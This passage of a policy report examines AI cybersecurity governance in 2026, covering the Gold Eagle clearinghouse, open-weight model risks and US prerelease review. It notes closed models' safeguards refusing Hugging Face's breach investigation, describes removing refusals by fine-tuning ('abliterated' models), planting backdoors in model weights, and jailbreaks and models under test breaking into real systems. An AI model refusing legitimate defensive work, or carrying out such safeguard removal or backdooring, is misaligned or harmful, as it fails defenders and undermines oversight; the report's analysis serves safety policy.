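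Many companies also run old versions of open-source libraries, which are ready-made components that programmers build into their software, and a patch for the newest version may not work on them. IBM and Red Hat run a programme called Lightwell that rewrites patches for older versions, and they say it has fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that Lightwell's customers get these fixes directly, while everyone else waits for the public release. The companies have not named the libraries or said how serious the flaws were, so people outside the programme cannot tell whether they are at risk.

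### Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse

The June executive order created a clearinghouse to reduce some of these delays, and the White House launched it on July 14 as Gold Eagle. The Treasury Department runs it with CISA and the Department of War. It is supposed to coordinate the search for flaws so that organisations do not duplicate each other's work, then confirm the flaws, decide which are most urgent and help distribute patches. The White House (2026) promised coordination "at a speed and scale never seen before". Participation is voluntary.

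Reports go into VINCE, an existing system at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Gold Eagle's software checks them and removes duplicates. A report that meets the requirements starts a case in VINCE, where analysts can work with the maintainer on a fix. CISA says this adds to the private sector's own work rather than replacing it (ExecutiveGov, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, 2026).

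A good clearinghouse could save maintainers from reading duplicate reports of the same flaw. The government also knows which industries criminals and hostile states are targeting, so it could help maintainers decide what to fix first. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that warning people about a flaw and telling them what to do is an important job for the government.

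But most researchers will probably keep reporting flaws directly to maintainers. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said that the team behind VINCE lacks the funding for enough analysts to handle a programme of this size, so reports could wait for weeks or months. She also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would be a "juicy target" for hackers. The same worry applies to Anthropic's own list, which is much longer than any single maintainer's.

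Companies also need to trust the system before they will report flaws to it. When Gold Eagle launched, the main legal protections for companies sharing such information were set to expire on September 30, 2026, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Moussouris pointed out that the Treasury lacks the long relationships with researchers that CISA and the VINCE team have.

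There is little evidence of what Gold Eagle has achieved. At launch, the White House said it was already receiving reports and prioritising patches, according to CyberScoop. There appears to be no public count of the flaws it has confirmed or helped to fix. Moussouris had urged the government to record a baseline at the start, because without one nobody could tell whether the clearinghouse had helped.

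### Defenders without access

A small hospital or bank rarely writes the software it runs, so it usually needs patches, and staff to install them, more than it needs a powerful model. The White House's June order directs CISA to give rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities easier access to security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Some of these organisations use specialised industrial equipment that they cannot patch, so they have to protect it in other ways, such as limiting what can connect to it.

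Foreign organisations have less secure access to these programmes. Glasswing's June expansion included partners abroad, but the export ban on Mythos 5 came ten days later, and US organisations regained access first. An electricity company abroad that had planned its security work around the model could have lost access suddenly, before it had finished fixing the flaws it had found.

Safeguards can also shut out defenders at home, because attackers and the people investigating them can make the same request. An investigator may need to show a model the intruder's commands and code and ask what they do. Safeguards on closed models blocked Hugging Face's investigation of its July 2026 break-in, so its staff used open-weight models, where no developer's classifier could stop the work.

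A weaker model that Hugging Face's staff could use immediately helped them more than a stronger one that refused their requests. This is a good reason not to assume that the strongest model is always the most useful to defenders. The staff already had evidence of a break-in and needed help interpreting it, which probably takes less skill than finding an unknown flaw in OpenBSD. But this is only one case, and Hugging Face was unusually well prepared because sharing open-weight models is its main business.

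Anthropic has since tried to help defenders more without giving them direct control of its strongest model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that Claude Security can now use Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code. The customer receives a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot ask Mythos 5 to write an attack. That suits routine repairs better than a live investigation, in which each answer leads to a new question. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products, and its verification programme loosens the classifiers for approved professionals. Either could have helped Hugging Face, but only if the company had signed up before the attack.

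## Who finds weaknesses first when open-weight models are exempt?

If the government does not review an open-weight model before publication, only the developer and anyone it invites can find a weakness before attackers have a copy. After publication, official testers, security companies, customers and attackers all work on the same weights. In 2026 CAISI and UK AISI tested important Chinese open-weight models within weeks of release. That is fast, but nobody can fix the copies already downloaded. Anyone with a copy can also remove most of the model's safeguards, so what an open-weight model can do matters more than how well it refuses harmful requests.

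### What publication makes permanent

A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can never make an open-weight model closed again. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call this one of the defining features of managing open-weight risks. Z.AI, which developed GLM-5.2 and publishes its weights, wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety.

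In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. People were downloading that model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

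A developer can publish a corrected version, but it helps only the people who switch to it. A company that has built and tested a product around one version may not want to repeat the work. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists providers' inability to change or withdraw open-weight models as a benefit. That inability also prevents providers from fixing flaws in copies people already have.

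Safeguards are also hard to preserve. Anyone with the weights can run the model without classifiers or monitoring, and can fine-tune it (train it further) to remove refusals. CBS News found that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", meaning altered to stop refusing. Peter Garraghan, the founder of Mindgard, said every open-weight model has such a version. The count probably includes many variants of the same models and does not measure how many people use them to cause harm, but it suggests that an attacker can often download an altered model instead of making one.

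Refusals can also weaken by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data made models less safe. A company that adapts a model for its help desk could weaken its refusals without noticing.

The developer also cannot see how people use downloaded copies. If someone plans an attack with Kimi K3 on their own servers, Moonshot has no account to close and no records to search. Many users still go through a provider, however. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of AI systems. The companies hosting those models could screen requests, but an attacker can avoid that screening by running a private copy.

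Running a private copy of the largest models is expensive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. This reduces the risk somewhat, but criminal gangs and hostile states can afford to rent servers.

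### Can safeguards survive in the weights?

Developers of earlier open-weight models often judged the risk by how frequently the released version refused dangerous requests. That refusal rate is a poor guide to what an attacker could turn the model into. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make the most dangerous versions of it that it could, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The company assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing power, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

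The altered model refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and kept its general abilities, so trained refusals would have offered almost no protection against such an attacker. OpenAI was reassured by the model's limited abilities. On four biology tests, the version OpenAI had trained to be dangerous beat the company's closed model o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. Every version failed all the simulated network attacks unless it received hints.

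The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the altered model did not reach "High" capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. "High" is the company's label for a model that could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. OpenAI was judging its own product. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge using fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a determined attacker might have got further.

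OpenAI also asked how much gpt-oss added to what other open-weight models could already do. On most biology tests, another open-weight model scored about as well. This comparison is reasonable for one release but works poorly for a long series of them, because each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little while the best open-weight model becomes steadily more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend considering the absolute risk as well. Their reassuring result is already out of date for newer models, because Kimi K3 has completed a simulated network attack without human help.

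In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights by removing documents on certain biological topics from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They used harmless but related knowledge as a stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments) of fine-tuning on relevant text, while earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

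The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried, alone or together, withstood their strongest attacks. It is also unclear how well filtering works outside their experiment. OpenAI had filtered the data for gpt-oss and roughly halved some of the biological material, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar model without the same reduction.

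*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026) questions the main result. It argues that filtering may add little or no resistance once researchers account for differences in how the models represent what they have learned. If so, the filtered models may have been slow to relearn for reasons unrelated to the missing documents.

A month later, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reported a stronger method that filters the data and also suppresses the unwanted knowledge during training. To restore the missing knowledge, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. The model had only 1 billion parameters, and a more efficient attack than those tested could reduce the advantage.

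Filtering out whole documents also discards harmless text, since otherwise harmless documents often contain a few unwanted passages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) studies filtering individual tokens instead.

All this research is promising, but it used models much smaller than current ones. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Casper and colleagues also think filtering works best when a developer can leave out a whole field of science. They consider it an open question whether filtering can remove the ability to attack computers without removing the ability to defend them. Filtering may therefore help least with cyber capabilities, the risk that the US review programme covers.

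Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. Better safeguards can make this slower and more expensive, which would still stop some people.

### A simplified race to find a flaw

The numbers below illustrate how a review affects who finds a flaw first. They are not estimates for any real model.

Suppose a model has one flaw that would take a reviewer 30 days on average to find. The reviewer has the same chance of finding it each day, however long they have already searched. The probability that they miss it in a *T*-day review is then e^(−*T*/30), where e is about 2.718. For a 30-day review, this is about 0.37.

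Suppose also that the developer fixes the flaw if the reviewer finds it, and that friendly researchers and attackers search equally fast after release. Each group then has a 50% chance of being the first to find a flaw the reviewer missed. For a closed model, attackers therefore find the flaw first with probability 0.37 × 0.5, or about 0.18, compared with 0.50 without a review.

Who finds a flaw first matters less for an open-weight model, because the flaw stays in the downloaded copies whoever finds it. The probability that people download a flawed model is 0.37 after a review and 1.00 without one.

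| Length of review | Closed model: attackers find the flaw first | Open-weight model: the flaw is in the downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 days | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 7 days | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| 30 days | 0.18 | 0.37 |

The short reviews achieve little here, which is worrying because real testers have often had only a few days. The table also shows why a review before release could do more for an open-weight model. After a closed model is released, friendly researchers can still protect it by finding weaknesses before attackers do. If they were three times as fast as attackers, the closed-model figures would fall to 0.25 without a review and 0.09 after a 30-day review, while the open-weight figures would not change.

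In their July letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, made a common argument for openness, that open models "allow vulnerabilities to be discovered and remediated". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. The companies are probably right that publishing the weights helps friendly researchers discover flaws. It is less certain that the flaws would be fixed, because everyone with a copy of the model would have to replace it.

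The illustration covers only one flaw, but real models have many. If a model had ten independent flaws like this one, a 30-day review would find all of them only about 1% of the time and would miss about four on average. Some flaws also take much longer to find than others, and a reviewer will mostly find the easy ones.

A flaw may also remain after someone finds it. The developer may need weeks to retrain the model and may decide to release it without fixing the flaw. If a well-meaning researcher publishes a flaw in an open-weight model, careful users can protect themselves, but attackers learn that every old copy has it.

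The biggest problem is that the illustration treats all flaws alike. If a malicious web page can take control of an agent, the victim is the person running the agent, who has a strong reason to install a corrected version. A jailbreak mostly endangers other people, and an attacker who has the weights does not need one, because they can remove the refusals. Fixing every known jailbreak in an open-weight model before publication would barely slow that attacker down.

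Capability tests are therefore more informative than safeguard tests for open-weight models, since they can measure what the model will still do once its refusals are gone. But the developer has to act on the result before publication, for example by delaying the release. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers who plan to publish the weights start worrying at a lower level of capability, because they will have few controls afterwards.

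### Who examines open-weight models, and how soon?

CAISI has published several assessments of Chinese open-weight models. NIST announced the first, an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, in September 2025, about eight months after the release of R1, the oldest of them. But CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in the same month that Moonshot released it, and its later work has been similarly quick.

| Model | Release | Official assessment | Main finding |
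|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | CAISI tested it in November | The most capable Chinese model at its release |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | By April 2026 | CAISI tested it in April and reported on May 1 | About 8 months behind the leading US models overall |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | CAISI dated its report July 8, 22 days later | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
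| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026, as a service; weights due by July 27 | UK AISI and CAISI reported on July 23, 7 days later | Better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading US models |

The public may have waited longer for the GLM-5.2 report than its date suggests. The report includes the company's market value on July 17, so CAISI probably published it at least 31 days after the model's release.

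The August exemption did not delay any of these assessments, because they all came before it. The exemption could matter more for American open-weight models, whose developers might well have agreed to a review.

Kimi K3 shows how a staged release can help. Moonshot offered it first as a service, so the two institutes could report four days before the weights were due. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack networks. Moonshot could still have acted on the findings, but outsiders could not force it to, and four days is very little time to retrain a model of that size.

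Independent tests can correct a developer's own account. DeepSeek's published results put V4 Pro roughly level with US models released about two months earlier. CAISI's tests, some of which were not public, put it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. Z.ai reported no results for GLM-5.2 on cyber capabilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, so CAISI's report filled a gap.

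GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious questions about hacking but none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to develop an exploit. It resisted every publicly known hijacking attack that CAISI tried. It answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the US models did, but CAISI measured only how willingly and in how much detail the models answered, not whether the answers were correct. CAISI's report therefore gives little evidence of how much GLM-5.2 could help someone make a biological weapon.

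CAISI left the model's own refusals in place for all these tests and noted that people can remove them. Leaving them in place probably had little effect on the exploit score, because GLM-5.2 never refused those tasks. The biology results, however, show only the minimum that an attacker could get from the model. Safeguards also mostly did not interfere with UK AISI's cyber tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, though V4 Pro occasionally refused.

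China also tests its own open-weight models. In July 2025 CAICT, a government research institute, published results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), and rated nine of them medium risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT has found serious risks in some tests but has anonymised most of the reported results. Without the models' names, these results are of little help to a company choosing between them.

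Private security companies often test things that governments do not. Irregular ran its own copy of Kimi K3 and found that K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. K3 solved none of the tasks in a harder set involving real software. Mindgard reported a jailbreak in Kimi 2.6. Even if Moonshot had fixed it, people who already had the model would have had to download the fixed version.

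### Backdoors and the customer's share of the work

Other companies have planted backdoors to see whether anyone would notice. ProjectDiscovery hid one in an Alibaba model and said that "almost nothing you run today would notice" such an attack. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe found that they could plant a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters, according to Help Net Security. Their attack targets a kind of built-in memory in some newer models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

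These experiments show that tampering is possible and hard to detect, but not that it is common. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so they knew what to look for. An attacker who planted a backdoor and uploaded the altered model under a familiar name could remain the only person who knew it was there. Attackers have also hidden harmful programs in model files. Some of these files use a format that can run code as soon as someone opens them.

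Catching all this falls mainly to the companies that run the models. Microsoft and NVIDIA's guidance, published in October 2026, sorts the risks into five categories and 30 more specific types. It advises companies to record an unsigned model as an open risk. Companies should also keep checking a model after they start using it, since someone may discover a new weakness or alter the repository that distributes it.

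The guidance recommends controls that a company can change quickly, such as filters, limits on use and human oversight, in case a corrected model does not arrive in time. It also tells companies to act promptly on reports of new weaknesses, because attackers may be reading the same reports.

This is sensible advice for a large company with a security team, but a small business may have nobody who can follow it. Following it also protects only the companies that run the models and their customers. If an attacker uses an unfiltered copy of Kimi K3 against a hospital, the safeguards other companies have put on their own copies don't protect the hospital.

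### Can tests of closed models warn about open ones?

If open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months, the government could review only closed models and still learn what open ones will soon be able to do. This may be the best argument for the exemption, though officials have not publicly made it. The argument depends on how long the lag is and whether the warning reaches people who can use it.

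Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates the lag at about four months in general. UK AISI found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks for two Chinese models, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, overall abilities | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
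| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall abilities | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The figures differ partly because the tests cover different abilities. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) summarises CAISI's results as showing a gap that widens over time, while UK AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed. Both could be true, but the cyber figures matter more for a programme concerned with hacking.

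Even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). At that rate, a lag of four to seven months means that the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight models can. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, so the difference may have grown even if the lag in months had not.

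Defenders can use the lag to estimate roughly when open-weight models will catch up with a closed model. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, broke through UK AISI's hardened Zero Energy network. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one of them could do the same between January and April 2027. UK AISI cautions that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that closed models made in spring 2026, so this could happen considerably later.

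Attackers may also benefit from the lower prices of open-weight models. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 71 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. V4 Pro does not get as far, but a later model at a similar price might be worth using even if it succeeded only once in 50 attempts.

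### Does Kimi K3 shorten the warning?

UK AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag does not include Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI later reported that K3 completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small company, in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete it, in April 2026. By that measure, open-weight models were only about three months behind.

But K3 was less reliable than Mythos Preview. It completed the network in one of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, while the best closed models had completed it in six or seven of ten. K3 was also much weaker at developing exploits. On 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never gained the ability to run its own code, the most serious outcome of an exploit. The best closed models gained that ability on 20 of the flaws on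 average.

Irregular's results are similar. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. Closed models first solved some of them in early 2026, and K3 followed within months. Irregular thinks that the gap may be shrinking on some long tasks but that the best closed models are still clearly more reliable.

K3 therefore shortens the time until an open-weight model can occasionally do something new, but it's unclear whether it shortens the time until one can do it reliably. Even occasional success matters to defenders, because someone running a private copy can try again as often as they can afford, and no provider will close their account. On simple tasks, defenders may get no warning at all, as when Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws as Fable 5.

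The lag could also change for reasons that are hard to measure. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is weaker at hacking than in other areas. A White House official has accused Moonshot of improperly extracting data from US models through distillation, according to The Straits Times. If the accusation is true, the US models' safeguards may have blocked many of the answers that would have taught K3 to write attacks. The cyber lag would then depend partly on how well those safeguards work, and a developer that trained on its own hacking data might catch up faster.

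### What is a secret warning worth?

A review of closed models can give early warning that a certain level of ability is coming. People would still have to test each open-weight model to find out whether it has a backdoor, how easily a malicious web page could hijack it and whether its developer filtered the training data.

Even the general warning helps only the people who receive it. The US threshold is classified, and CAISI has paused its public reports on American models. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 does include scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as comparisons. But those scores became public in July, after all three models were already in use outside their developers, and they cover only the tests CAISI chose for GLM-5.2.

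How much harm secrecy does depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a 30-day review finds a dangerous new ability, and open-weight models reach the same level four to seven months after the closed model's release. If the finding were published at the end of the review, defenders would have all of those months to prepare. If it were kept secret permanently, most of them would have to rely on whatever the developer, UK AISI or private testers chose to publish.

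Officials could still use a secret finding to warn power companies privately, or to make sure that trusted partners look for the kinds of flaws the model is good at finding. But small hospitals, foreign companies and volunteers who maintain open-source software might hear nothing, and attackers will be able to use open-weight models against them too.

Testers can publish useful warnings without revealing the details of a test. UK AISI has published how often Astra completed the Zero Energy network, how long it took and what it cost, but not instructions for repeating the attack. Defenders can use those figures to decide what to protect first. Because they have four to seven months at most, they would probably do better to limit what can connect to their vulnerable systems than to wait for every flaw to be patched.

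## What does review before release cost?

Review before release can delay products, put pressure on companies that would rather not take part, and give an intelligence agency early knowledge of unpatched software flaws. The clearest delay in summer 2026 was the 13 days between OpenAI giving GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved companies and opening it to the public. The worst recorded harm came from testing itself, when models under evaluation broke into real organisations' systems.

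### How much delay is 30 days?

The median gap between a leading company's frontier releases was 49 days in early 2026, down from about 170 in 2023, according to a tracker cited by R&D World (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch AI's finding that the lead on its index of general ability has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with models typically holding it for about seven weeks.

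A 30-day review would fill about 61% of the time between releases, compared with 18% in 2023. The delay would hurt a company most if no other company had to wait. A model that would have led for 49 days would lead for only 19 if it were delayed by 30 days and the next rival kept to its schedule. If all the leading companies waited 30 days, they would still release in the same order and just as often, but customers would get each model a month later.

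A developer can shorten the delay by running the review alongside its own final tests. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published the day of the August 4 meeting, reports that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Submitting late makes the results more relevant to the version people will use, but leaves the developer less other work to do during the review.

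Under the framework, employees would also have limited access to the model during the review. These employees seem to be the developer's own staff, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The limit could hurt a company that uses its newest model for its own research and programming more than a late launch would. It would also reduce the risk from internal use, which many earlier proposals for governing AI ignored.

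Review would also take officials' time. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each submitted a model every 49 days for a full 30-day review, officials would have about two models to examine at any time. That would be a lot for CAISI to handle on $10 million a year, though the framework reportedly divides the work among several agencies.

### The launches that waited in summer 2026

On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6. It was the first time the government had asked this of an American AI company before a release. OpenAI had already been showing the model to officials for about a month. It gave around 20 companies access on June 26 and released the model to the public on July 9.

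Accounts differ on how much control the government had over that first group. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) says the government approved the companies, while OpenAI said only that it had told the government which companies were taking part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*.

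The White House cleared the wider launch after technical testing and talks with OpenAI's executives, according to DW (2026). It is unclear what the extra 13 days achieved. OpenAI said its most powerful version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. UK AISI's later test partly supports this, since Sol never completed the hardened Zero Energy network.

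Few other launches seem to have waited for the government. Forlini notes that Google gave officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, but mentions no delay. Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its June target, and the company said in July that it was "productively engaged" with the government about its models, according to eWeek's *Google Gemini 3.5 Pro Misses June Launch Target*. But Reuters, summarising a Bloomberg report, said Google was still trying to improve the model, particularly at coding, so government review was probably not the main cause of the delay. Fable 5 differs because the government ordered Anthropic to withdraw it after release.

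Officials did not complete the framework until August, so none of these companies was waiting for a review under finished rules. Much of the cost that summer came from uncertainty. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, called the restrictions "hugely bearish" for investors. A fixed 30-day limit should be easier to plan around than an open-ended request, if officials keep to it.

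Companies also delay their own work for safety reasons. OpenAI paused some model development for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. The public waited about as long for GPT-5.6.

OpenAI's strongest objection to the June restrictions was that they kept its best tools from people defending computer systems. Under the order, the 30-day review comes before even trusted partners get the model, so those defenders would wait too. Attackers who planned to use the same model would wait just as long, so the defenders would keep the same head start over them. But attackers who rely on open-weight models would not have to wait, and defenders could lose up to 30 days of preparation against them during a full review.

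### Who gains when a rival is exempt?

David Sacks warned in June that restricting American models would endanger the country's lead over China. Axios supported this concern by citing two security evaluations that it said showed Chinese systems had caught up with the best US models on cybersecurity. In the official tests described earlier, however, Chinese systems lagged by several months, which does not support the claim that they had caught up.

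If open-weight models generally trail closed models by about four months, as Epoch AI estimates, a 30-day delay would still leave closed models about three months ahead when customers get them. Many customers also choose open-weight models for other reasons, such as price. DeepSeek charged about $0.87 for a million tokens of output from V4 Pro, compared with $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to R&D World. A 30-day delay would probably not change the choice of customers who are willing to use a weaker model to save that much.

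The exemption could help American companies that are trying to catch up, including makers of less advanced closed models, which the framework also seems likely to exempt. But Nolan reports that some smaller developers worry it could hurt them because customers will prefer closed models that appear "government-approved". Companies that publish weights did not know whether they could submit a model for review voluntarily. If a bank or public agency asks suppliers for evidence of a government review, an exempt developer may have none.

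Taking part also places burdens on developers beyond the delay, and large companies can handle them more easily. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to plan for staff with security clearances and for ways to protect confidential information. Ropes & Gray warns companies to study the protections for their intellectual property before they hand over a model. Storing the weights in another place also creates another opportunity to steal them. To address this risk, the framework reportedly includes high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses the model.

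### Is a voluntary review really voluntary?

A developer can legally decline a review. But the government also buys from developers, shares security information with them and, under the order, helps choose trusted partners. Levi and colleagues say companies that refuse review could be at a disadvantage in all three areas. Ropes & Gray adds that a voluntary scheme can become a "standard of care", the level of caution expected of a responsible company. If an unreviewed model later caused serious damage, its developer would have to explain why it skipped a review that its competitors went through.

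Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The summer's events partly support that criticism. On June 12 Anthropic refused a request to withdraw Fable 5 and received a binding order the same day. Two weeks later OpenAI accepted a request to limit GPT-5.6 but objected to the process. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that by July 10 the government had approved both companies' most powerful models before their wide release.

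Officials issued the Fable 5 order over a jailbreak in a model already on sale, so it does not show what would happen to a company that simply declined a review. Not all industry leaders saw President Trump's AI order on prerelease review as a disguised licensing requirement. Victoria Espinel, who leads the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed its "voluntary and phased approach", according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026).

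For the few companies at the frontier, the arrangement in June and July was close to licensing in practice. In some ways it was worse for them, because a licensing law would normally set criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal, while an informal request from the White House need not include any of these. The August framework may have helped by setting a time limit, but Nolan's source said that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" was clearly defined. If a leading company declines a review and still keeps its government contracts, it will be clearer how voluntary the scheme is.

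### The NSA's double role

The NSA helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, but it also breaks into foreign computers to collect intelligence. Its director has traditionally also led US Cyber Command, which carries out military operations in cyberspace. The officials who decide whether a model is dangerous may therefore have their own uses for it.

An intelligence agency that tests models before release could have conflicts of interest. It might want to keep a capable model away from foreign customers for longer than public safety requires. It could learn what a new model can do before the people it spies on can prepare. It might also find flaws in widely used software during a test and prefer to exploit them rather than report them.

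The argument for giving the NSA this role is that its experts can judge whether a model's methods would work against well-defended targets, and few civilian agencies have comparable knowledge. The director must also consult the head of CISA, which has a defensive mission. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, told Nolan that oversight should be in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". The NSA could advise such an agency without making the final decision.

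### Who decides whether to reveal a software flaw?

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to report a software flaw to the maker or keep it secret for intelligence, law enforcement or military use. The rules, which the White House published in November 2017, cover flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known.

The agency that knows of the flaw submits it, with a recommendation, to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. Agencies with an interest in the flaw have five business days to agree or object. If any object, specialists have another seven business days to look for a compromise.

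If that fails, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if necessary. The board includes intelligence and defence officials as well as representatives of civilian departments such as Commerce, Treasury and State. Its members consider how many people use the software, how much harm an attacker could do, how useful the flaw would be to the government, and how likely someone else is to find it. If they decide to keep a flaw secret, they review that decision every year.

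This procedure was designed for a time when people found flaws slowly. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws through it in 2023. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counted around 1,500 high- and critical-severity flaws disclosed by 21 organisations in June 2026 alone, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview.

Suppose a model under review found 500 new flaws and agencies disagreed about all of them. The board would need more than 80 hours to discuss them, even at ten minutes each. It could save time by agreeing to disclose every flaw unless an agency made a specific case for secrecy. A less careful board might approve the recommendations in batches, which would give more influence to whoever wrote them.

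A large number of AI-discovered flaws would also weaken the argument for secrecy. The government can keep a flaw to itself only until someone else finds it. If the model is about to go on sale, thousands of customers may soon be able to find it too, which favours telling the software's maintainers immediately. But the NSA might still want to use a flaw for a few weeks, and the maintainers might be unable to patch hundreds of flaws at once, as Glasswing's backlog shows. The government would then have to decide which to report first.

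Press accounts of the framework do not explain whether flaws found during a review go through this process. Under the equities rules, agreements with companies may limit what the government can disclose, so confidentiality terms could complicate disclosure. A good agreement would protect the developer's secrets while letting testers report flaws in other people's software. Testers can also avoid much of the problem by using known flaws or purpose-built networks, as UK AISI does with its cyber ranges. Since the US benchmark is classified, outsiders cannot tell whether it works this way.

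### Political use and secret findings

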